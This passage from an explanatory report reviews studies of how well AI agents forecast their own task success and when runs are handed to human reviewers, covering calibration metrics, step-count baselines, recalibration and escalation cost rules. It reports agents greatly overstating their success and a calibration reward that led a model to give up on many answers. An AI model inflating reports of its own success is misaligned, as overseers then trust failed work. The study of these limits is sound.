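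Overconfidence also shrank during these runs, with mean confidence falling from 77% halfway to 65% at the end, while 31% of the runs succeeded. This seems to contradict the results on HotpotQA and ALFWorld, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues compared the same runs at their midpoint and end, so the success rate stayed fixed and only the confidence could change. Lin and colleagues compared step numbers, and the runs that reach a late step are mostly failures. An operator with an agent at step 40 can't know whether that is the middle of the run or the end, so the comparison by step number is the relevant one.

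### Does stated confidence beat counting steps?

If long runs usually fail, an operator could ignore the agent's forecasts and just count steps. Lin and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression that predicts success from the step number alone. They fitted it on some runs and scored it on others.

| Agent and task | Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
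| | Recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| | Step count | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| | Step count | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Recalibrated | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| | Step count | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step count beat the stated forecast on all three measures for both models. Successful runs finish early, while failing ones tend to continue towards the limit. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. On HotpotQA, two thirds of Qwen's runs took exactly three steps, so the step count revealed little about which would succeed. The stated forecasts ranked those runs slightly better and gave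 less accurate probabilities, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's runs were even more uniform, and the step count ranked them no better than chance. Gemini's stated forecasts ranked them clearly better but were much worse calibrated.

Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is far below chance, meaning that a forecast from a failing run was usually higher than one from a successful run. Recalibration then lowered TC-ECE to almost 0. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the scores, so it flattened them to about 0.11, the share of forecasts that came from successful runs. That share is lower than the 32% of runs that succeeded because failing runs last longer and contribute more forecasts. A constant forecast of 0.11 has a Brier score of 0.11 × 0.89, or 0.098, the same as the recalibrated forecasts. An evaluator who looked only at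 TC-ECE would have ranked this forecast first, even though it can't distinguish failing runs from successful ones.

Lin and colleagues conclude that an operator would do better to ignore Llama's forecasts than to trust them, which is right if a single threshold is applied throughout the run. But the gaps in the earlier table imply that Llama's mean forecast rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.83 in the last ten, when over 80% of the remaining runs went on to fail. This rise alone would lower the pooled AUROC, which compares early forecasts with late ones. The forecasts could still rank runs correctly at any given step, but we can't tell from the pooled AUROC whether they do.

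### Why the length of the run leaks the answer

A step-count baseline must use only what an operator knows during the run, which excludes the run's final length. On HotpotQA, 77% of runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. When Lin and colleagues added the final length to the baseline, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645, which would have made the agent's own forecasts look poor by comparison.

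A checkpoint placed at a fraction of the run, such as a quarter of the way through, also depends on the run's final length. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published failure predictor and scored it at both fractional checkpoints and fixed step numbers. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% point and 0.566 at a fixed step number that gave it a similar amount of the run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

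Measuring progress as a fraction of the run can even reverse the sign of the gap. On HotpotQA, the agent was underconfident at step 1 but appeared overconfident in the first quarter of its runs. The first step of a three-step run is already a third of the way through, so the first quarter contains only the opening steps of longer runs, and those runs mostly fail.

Giving every run the same total weight causes a similar problem. Suppose half of all runs succeed in three steps and half fail in six, and nothing at step 1 distinguishes them, so the true probability of success at that point is 0.5. If each run's weight is spread evenly over its steps, the step 1 forecast has a weight of 1/3 in a successful run and 1/6 in a failing one, so a forecast of 0.67 gets the best expected Brier score. Lin and colleagues report a TC-ECE weighted by run alongside the ordinary one. Raghu and colleagues also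 scale their weights to the final length of each run, so their proof doesn't strictly cover their own experiments.

### Scoring the moment of handoff

Forecasts that are calibrated at every step can still be wrong when a handoff happens. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed, every run has 20 steps, and each forecast of success is either 0.8 or 0.2. Each forecast has an 80% chance of being 0.8 in a successful run and a 20% chance in a failing run, independently of the other forecasts in that run. At any given step, 80% of the runs with a forecast of 0.8 succeed, and 20% of those with a forecast of 0.2 do, so the agent is calibrated.

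Suppose the shop instead hands over a run the first time its forecast drops to 0.2. With 20 chances to drop, the forecast reaches that level at some point in 99% of the successful runs and practically all the failing ones, so staff take over almost every run. About half of those runs would have succeeded, rather than the 20% forecast. The forecasts are wrong because each is made without taking the earlier ones into account. An evaluator can detect this by calculating the signed gap at the moment of handover.

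Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, measured how far a separate predictor's confidence was from actual outcomes when it stopped coding runs early. The predictor stops a run when its estimated probability of success or of failure reaches 0.95, and Cao tested it on agents absent from its training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Cao found no broad differences in error between the ten agents, but two errors persisted through every check. After a correction for how often each agent succeeds, the predictor overstated the success of GPT-5 mini by about 0.14 and the failure of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 0.11, which an average over all ten agents would have hidden. Cao could not confirm either error on a second benchmark. There, the predictor never stopped a GPT-5 mini run for predicted success,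 and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet the criterion for persistence that Cao had set in advance.

Once an agent's runs are being handed to a human, nobody learns whether the agent would have finished them successfully. Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to switch the handoff rule off during the test, or to correct for its effect on which forecasts they see. When a fixed step budget cuts a run short, Raghu and colleagues' method scores it using an estimate of its chance of success at that point. The method assumes that the cutoff is unrelated to how the run is going, so it doesn't cover a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail.

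### Hard tasks, late steps and failing attempts

A forecast can be higher in successful runs than in failing ones because the task is easy, because the step number indicates the outcome, or because the forecast reflects signs that this particular attempt is going well. Hathidara separates these three reasons with four versions of AUROC, which compare different sets of forecasts and require several attempts at each task. The table gives the results for an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent on 128 ALFWorld tasks, over all steps.

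| Comparison | Forecasts compared | Stated confidence | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any successful attempt with any failing one | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Between tasks | Same, but with each task's average confidence | 0.884 | – |
| Within a task | Successful and failing attempts at the same task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Within a task, same step | Same task and same step number | 0.633 | 0.5 |

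The step-number column treats earlier steps as more likely to belong to a success. This rule beats the agent's stated confidence both in the pooled comparison and within tasks. It can't help when the two forecasts being compared come from the same step, where only foresight about the particular attempt can raise the score. The agent showed some foresight in that comparison, with an interval of 0.565–0.715, but the estimate depends on only 20 tasks with both successes and failures. Restricting the comparison to the first three steps also removes most of the effect of step number, and the pooled figures there were 0.689 for stated confidence and 0.499 for step number.

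Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show how much task difficulty can inflate a pooled score. In their example, one agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, although it can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. In the datasets they studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC compared different tasks or different models. On one dataset, a predictor based only on past failure rates scored 0.945 pooled and 0.5 within tasks. Monitors that used the first few steps of a run scored 0.50–0.55 within tasks. Some monitors improved later in the run, especially for weaker agents.

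The two kinds of knowledge support different handoff decisions. If a shop knows that its agent usually fails at warranty disputes, it can send them to staff before the agent starts. To interrupt a run at step 12, the shop needs evidence that this run is going worse than other attempts at the same kind of order.

### Training an agent to forecast its outcome

Hathidara also tried to improve the forecasts through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The Qwen2.5-7B agent attempted each ALFWorld training task six times. When an attempt ended, every step in it earned a reward based on

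1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the confidence stated at that step and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Like the Brier score, this favours stating the true chance of success. Hathidara trained four versions, with small differences in the reward, and a control that earned no reward for calibration, only for completing tasks and stating a confidence in the right format.

| | Untrained | Four trained versions |
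|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Mean confidence, all steps | 0.475 | 0.082–0.163 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

The calibration reward caused the drop in ECE, since the agent solved about as many tasks as before, roughly 20%, and the control's ECE didn't improve. But much of the drop comes from the agent learning how rarely a step belongs to a successful run. Failing runs last longer, so only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or 0.054. Across all versions of the agent, the share of steps in successful runs ranged from 4.6%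 to 5.7%, so stating that share at every step would have given Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores fall in the same range.

Hathidara acknowledges this and argues for the method using AUROC and the most confident steps. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56–66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49%, although the gain was not statistically clear for one version.

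The gain was mostly in telling tasks apart, and it was already present at the first step. There, before the agent had seen the result of any action, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.642–0.700. In a separate test without random sampling, the untrained agent stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step on all 64 tasks. Within tasks, no version met Hathidara's preset criterion for improvement, but these comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks each and could have missed a moderate gain.

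The training method may explain the result. When all six attempts at a task end the same way, the reward pushes the agent's confidence towards that outcome at every step, including the first. Such a group teaches the agent which tasks it fails, but doesn't include both good and bad attempts to compare.

On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, within-task AUROC improved by 0.070 over the first three steps on the tasks that allowed a direct comparison. But across all usable tasks, it was only 0.506 after training, compared with 0.517 for the control, so the calibration reward may not have caused the improvement.

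## How well do current agents predict their own success?

Most forecasts in the last section came from small open models playing household games or answering trivia questions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models of the time on real programming work. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines of code on average. A second copy of the same model then estimated the chance that the work would succeed.

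The second copy made forecasts at three stages. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code, but not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the run so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change), again without running it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
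| Mean forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Brier score after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

All three models overestimated their success rates by more than a factor of two. The constant forecast in the table uses each model's actual success rate as the prediction for every task. It scores much better than the model's own forecasts, and an operator could estimate that rate from a modest number of past tasks.

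The AUROCs are close to chance, but 100 tasks are too few to measure them well. For confidence stated after the work, the 95% interval is 0.46–0.70 for GPT and 0.42–0.67 for Claude, so either model's confidence could rank tasks no better than chance or moderately well. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small and frontier models on terminal tasks, removes part of this noise. Each model gives five forecasts per task before starting, and the evaluators compare their mean with the model's success rate over repeated attempts at that task.

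The overconfidence is much clearer than the ranking. Across all models and methods, 62% of forecasts on failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of forecasts on successful tasks were below 0.3. In ordinary reviews of finished patches, 72% of forecasts on failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, so an operator using 0.7 as the threshold would have accepted about 155 of the 216 failed patches.

### Doubt that doesn't separate good work from bad

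Recalibration can remove this overconfidence without making the forecasts much more useful. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the forecasts GPT made after attempting the tasks. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the order of the forecasts didn't change, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58.

Even the ECE of 0.01 probably understates the error on new tasks, since the researchers mention no separate test set for the correction. Platt scaling makes the mean forecast equal the success rate on the tasks used to fit it, so if the forecasts are bunched together, the ECE on those tasks will almost always be near 0. On 100 new tasks, a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.35 would typically differ from the observed success rate by about 0.04 through chance alone.

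Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models rank their work. All three had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewing copy of the model more confident. On one task, adding a dark-mode option to a web browser, the first forecast was 45% because the model lacked the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing copy raised the forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

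Forecasts made during the work fell as it went on, in both successful and failed runs. Claude's mean forecast dropped from 0.58 at the first checkpoint to 0.17 at the last, which turned a signed gap of +0.31 into −0.10. But its forecasts dropped slightly more in runs that succeeded (by 0.46) than in runs that failed (by 0.38), and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so an operator who tracked only the gap might wrongly conclude that Claude had learned something about its runs. Gemini was the exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

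The researchers also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its forecast. This lowered the ECE of all three models, to 0.30 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per task. GPT's forecasts dropped by almost the same amount on successful patches (0.11) as on failed ones (0.12), so subtracting a constant would have worked about as well. Claude's dropped by 0.08 on successful patches and 0.16 on failed ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This suggests that looking for bugs helped Claude tell successful patches from failed ones, but with 27 successes the improvement could still be chance.

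Two ways of combining the forecasts made before and after the work show that better calibration can come with worse ranking. For GPT, taking the lower forecast gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57, while taking the higher one worsened ECE to 0.44 but improved AUROC to 0.68. Claude's results followed the same pattern, although both samples are small.

Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, have since replaced all three, so the figures describe the start of 2026. The ban on running code also made the reviewer's job harder than it would be in practice, where coding agents can usually run at least some tests.

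### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) covered more models and a longer period. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in spring 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 airline tasks in which the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds.

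Each agent attempted every task five times. When it finished, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100 with the whole conversation still in context. The researchers chose this method because other methods need internal signals that the usual interfaces to frontier models don't provide.

| Measure | Trend on GAIA | Trend on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Clearly better in newer models | Better, but all models remain severely overconfident |
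| AUROC | Little improvement, and worse for some of the newest models | Some improvement from a low level |
| Brier score | Little improvement | Clear improvement |

The three measures did not improve together. On GAIA, newer agents got better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but no better at telling which questions they got wrong.

Ranking has stagnated on GAIA, but most agents still become somewhat more accurate there if they leave out their least confident answers. On τ-bench, most risk-coverage curves are indistinguishable from random selection even though ranking has improved, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 do modestly better. The τ-bench result matters for the refund agent because the benchmark is the closer match to its work. But the result comes from only 26 tasks, and attempting each one five times doesn't give 130 independent tests.

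Rising accuracy could explain some of the improvement in calibration, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that developers are training agents to be less overconfident. They describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but suppose an agent reports 0.95 confidence on every task. If its success rate rises from 50% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.05 and its Brier score from 0.45 to 0.09, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, so the AUROC is better evidence about whether agents have learned to recognise their own failures.

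Wrong answer keys can make an agent look overconfident, as with JEV's confident "errors". An earlier review found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. Removing those tasks raised almost every agent's predictability score, mainly by improving their calibration.

Claude Opus 4.5, which appears in both studies, stood out as well calibrated on GAIA but overestimated its success on SWE-bench Pro by 0.34. The studies also obtained these estimates differently. On GAIA the agent rated its own run, while on SWE-bench Pro a second copy reviewed a patch.

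### Estimators that read the whole run

Developers can train a separate estimator on records of an agent's runs instead of asking the agent how confident it is. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) propose a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. HTC takes the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote and summarises these probabilities in 48 numbers. The numbers describe how confidence changed from step to step, how unstable it was within a step, the first and last steps, and the length and shape of the run. A logistic regression turns them into a single probability of success.

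The researchers tested HTC on eight benchmarks. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the version of HTC that uses only the most useful of the 48 numbers. It covers short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

| | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
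| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

HTC's most impressive ECE, on Humanity's Last Exam, comes with its smallest gain in ranking. A calculation from the published Brier scores suggests that the agent solved about 10% of the questions. A constant forecast of 0.10 would then have a Brier score of 0.09, the same as HTC's. So HTC seems to have learned little on this benchmark beyond how rarely the agent succeeds. The gain is larger on SimpleQA, where HTC scores 0.14 and a constant forecast would score about 0.18 by the same calculation.

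Estimators transferred well between benchmarks when the tasks were similar. One trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, than one trained on HotpotQA. On GPQA, the SimpleQA estimator had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.304, about three times that of an estimator trained on GPQA.

An estimator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, gave poorly calibrated probabilities on Humanity's Last Exam, probably because it had learned the higher success rate of its original benchmark. Its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. It still ranked questions by likelihood of success about as well as an estimator trained on the exam itself, with an AUROC of 0.645 compared with 0.644. An operator could therefore keep the estimator but would have to refit the threshold.

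The researchers then trained one general estimator on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of the best estimator trained on GAIA, but its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686) and its Brier score was slightly worse (0.245 against 0.233). Forecasting 0.5 for every run would give a Brier score of 0.25.

HTC also has practical limits. It needs token probabilities, so the tests used models that expose them, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Another language model judged which runs had succeeded, and it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so some labels are wrong. The estimator takes a finished run as input, including its length, so it can help decide whether a person should check the result. These tests don't show whether it could interrupt the agent in time.

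### The last step and the weakest step

Simpler estimators summarise the confidence stated at each step. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* found that, of these, the minimum gave the lowest run ECE on ALFWorld, the household simulator, but that ranking them by AUROC reverses the order. WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a suitable product.

| Confidence used for the run | ECE, ALFWorld | AUROC, ALFWorld | ECE, WebShop | AUROC, WebShop |
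|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.306 | 0.913 | 0.335 | 0.863 |
| Mean of all steps | 0.286 | 0.783 | 0.342 | 0.758 |
| Lowest step | 0.255 | 0.667 | 0.329 | 0.608 |

On both benchmarks, the lowest step confidence is the best calibrated but the worst at ranking runs. An operator with a few labelled runs to set a threshold would do much better using the last step's confidence.

An AUROC of 0.913 is far above what coding agents achieved when reviewing their own patches, probably because the household simulator reveals the outcome. Failing runs tend to continue to the step limit, so an agent on its last step can often tell whether it has succeeded. Its confidence at that point helps an operator decide which finished runs to check, but comes too late to save a run in progress.

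The researchers also tested two changes to the agent. In the first, the agent kept its earlier confidence values and reasons for doubt in context as it worked. Without any training, this cut the last step's ECE on ALFWorld from 0.306 to 0.109 and raised its AUROC to 0.963. In the second, the agent reconsidered its action whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. This raised the success rate, but it often increased confidence more in failing runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs usually started out confident and had less room to rise. Even so, a threshold fitted to confidence before reconsideration may accept too many failures when applied to confidence after it.

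### Search results and error messages

If agents judge themselves better when the environment reveals the outcome, their confidence should also depend on their tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model answered questions without tools, then with a tool, and then after reinforcement learning had taught it to use the tool well. The researchers averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

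| Confidence on wrong answers | No tool | Tool | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Code, AIME 2024 maths | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its mistakes, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes, so the agent can see that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns text, and the agent may take the mere presence of text as support for its answer.

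The explanation is plausible, but the model used search for trivia and code for maths, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. The model was also still poorly calibrated when it used code. It was 87–89% confident in its wrong answers, and its ECE stayed above 0.5 on two sets of competition maths problems even after training for calibration. For the refund agent, the finding is a reason to measure orders settled from retrieved policy text separately from those where a payment system confirms or rejects the result.

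The researchers then tried to reduce the overconfidence by rewarding calibration during training. The same model's results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, show how misleading a calibration score can be.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no calibration reward | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
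| Separate rewards for right and wrong answers | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The second version has by far the best ECE and AUROC, but it gets only half as many questions right. Its reward is the same for right and wrong answers when the confidence is 0, so the model loses little by giving up. The third version's reward is always higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. It kept its accuracy and made a smaller, more useful gain. (Hathidara used a similar Brier-style reward and saw no such collapse in the number of tasks solved.) All the models in this study had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and either tool could have a different effect on much larger ones.

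### Guessing at facts is a different test

For models released in autumn 2026, the firm Artificial Analysis publishes a measure that sounds closely related. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

This rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know." The rate is 4% for two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort. For GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% in September on an earlier set of questions, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

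Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79% at maximum effort, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets about 12% of questions wrong. That implies a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) of about 57%. Models have still improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

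The hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than refusals. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong. One that gets 10 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 81 has a hallucination rate of 10%, although 47% of its answers are wrong. An operator who treats a refusal as a handoff needs coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. For Claude Fable 5.2, ignoring partial answers, these are about 91% and 13%.

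Knowing when to decline a factual question is also different from forecasting the outcome of a task. The hallucination rate doesn't involve probabilities, so it can't be used to check calibration or adjust a threshold. An agent can know every fact in the returns policy and still fail because a payment system times out. It can also be right to attempt a programming task with a 30% chance of success if tests will catch a failure, whereas guessing at a fact with the same odds would mislead the reader.

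*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) also tests whether an agent can tell if a task can be completed at all. It uses AUROC to measure how well the agent's probabilities separate feasible tasks from blocked ones. An agent handling refunds could score perfectly by recognising every order that is missing from the database, and still be unable to tell which of the remaining refunds it will get wrong.

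## Does handing over by confidence improve the final outcome?

Selective risk counts only the errors in accepted cases. A customer whose claim goes to a member of staff also needs the right decision, and staff make mistakes too. The accuracy of an AI system and its reviewers together is

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' accuracy on the other cases

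Many studies don't measure how accurate people are on the cases handed to them. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) classified medical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi, and passed uncertain ones to clinicians. The system's accuracy was 71.5% across all notes and 84.4% on the 72.3% of notes it kept. These figures imply that it would have been right on about 38% of the notes it passed on, but the researchers didn't measure how clinicians did on them. Overall accuracy would be 87% if clinicians were right on 95% of those notes, but 78% if they also found the notes confusing and were right on 60%.

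### The cost rule when reviewers make mistakes

The refund shop's threshold of 0.98 assumed a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that the reviewer is wrong in a share h of cases, and that a mistake costs L whoever makes it. A review then costs r plus an expected loss of hL, so the agent should act when

(1 − p)L ≤ r + hL, that is, when p ≥ 1 − h − r/L.

With L = $500, r = $10 and h = 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.93. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected loss from acting is $25. Review costs $10 and leaves the expected loss at $25, so the shop would be $10 worse off. Review is worth its price only if the reviewer's accuracy on the case is higher than the agent's by at least r/L, which is two percentage points here.

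The shop has to measure h, the staff's error rate, on the cases it hands over, because those cases may be hard for people too. Suppose staff are wrong on 5% of all claims but on 20% of those with blurry photos. The recalibrated agent from earlier sections hands over 200 blurry claims in every 1,000 and makes 8 errors on the rest. If the shop used an h of 0.05, it would expect 10 staff errors and a total cost of $11,000. At the 20% rate, staff actually make 40 errors and the total cost is $26,000. Review is still worthwhile for these claims because the agent would get 46% of them wrong. But the right threshold for blurry claims is 0.78, so the shop should let the agent act on one if its confidence is 0.85.

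Human review can lower accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of an environmental classifier, simulated reviewers of different abilities. The system handed over 44% of cases, and the classifier was already right on 93.05% of those. Without review, overall accuracy was 92.7%. It fell to 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time and rose to 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. The handoff rule also weighed the cost of missed events, so accuracy doesn't measure the whole outcome. The study recommends estimating reviewer accuracy from audited decisions.

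Those audits should copy the conditions of real reviews. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* warns that seeing an AI result can bias radiologists. If staff see the agent's proposed refund before deciding, the shop needs to measure h with the proposal on the screen.

### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose staff can review 20 claims an hour and the agent hands over 25. After eight hours, 40 claims are waiting, which is two hours of work. If the delay costs the shop $15 per claim, each review effectively costs $25 and the threshold drops from 0.93 to 0.90. A fixed threshold doesn't adjust to the queue, so the queue keeps growing.

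*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this situation for a language model whose uncertain queries join a queue for experts. The system learns how accurate the model is at each level of stated confidence, but it receives the correct answer to a query only after handing it over and waiting for an expert to answer it. A long queue therefore also delays the evidence needed to set the confidence threshold for handing over.

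When staff can't review every case that would benefit, the shop should start with the largest expected savings. The saving from one review is

(1 − p − h)L − r

Suppose the agent's confidence is 0.60 on one $500 order, and staff would be right 65% of the time. Reviewing it saves $15 on average. On another $500 order, the agent's confidence is 0.85 and staff would be right 98% of the time, so reviewing it saves $55 on average. Ranking by confidence alone would send staff the first order.

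The best way to rank cases can also depend on what share of them staff can review. In the environmental study, a handoff rule trained on the raw input data did best when reviewers could check 5–10% of cases. Chow's rule did best at 15–20%, and selective classification did best at 30–50%.

### Escalation studies with a perfect reviewer

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a system that decides when a language model should hand a content moderation decision to a human. A regression model estimates whether the language model's yes-or-no verdict is right, using its token probabilities, its stated confidence and any sign in its output that the evidence or the policy is inconclusive. They calculated the cost of a review from staff time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers it would drive away. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. They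 set the threshold where the cost on validation data was lowest, usually near 0.5.

Their cost formula assumes reviewers catch every error they see. It also counts each catch twice, because it charges only for errors the system misses and then subtracts the same amount for each error a reviewer catches. With calibrated scores, this double counting raises the best threshold from 0.36 to 0.68. If each catch is counted once, a review at this price is worthwhile only when the verdict has less than a 36% chance of being right. But reversing such a verdict would cost less than a review, so at these prices the gate should never call a reviewer on cost grounds alone.

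The gate's record of why a case is uncertain may be more useful. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases that the policy doesn't cover to improve the policy. Reviewers can't reliably decide the uncovered cases because they have no rule to apply.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also treat the reviewer as always right, since the correct answer in their tests is the decision that people originally made. Their results show how much the choice of model affects how much work reaches staff. The hint accuracy at which a model escalated half its decisions was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted value was above 100%, which implies that they would escalate more than half their decisions even if the hint was always right.

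The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models' average beliefs ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was 75–80%. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini's average belief (80%) was close to its average accuracy (78%), but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

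Overconfidence didn't necessarily lead to fewer handoffs. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, yet it was among the most cautious models. An operator who lets a model decide when to escalate therefore has to measure both the model's calibration and its implied threshold, and remeasure them after changing models.

### How much review does a reliability target require?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the least human review needed to meet a target for overall accuracy. It tests 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence.

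The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases, requiring an estimated accuracy five percentage points above the target. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower 95% confidence limit on overall accuracy met the target. No clinicians reviewed the cases that the agents handed over, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. Two systems with almost the same accuracy gave these results for a target of 76%:

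| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases handed over | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 82.8% | 85.6% |
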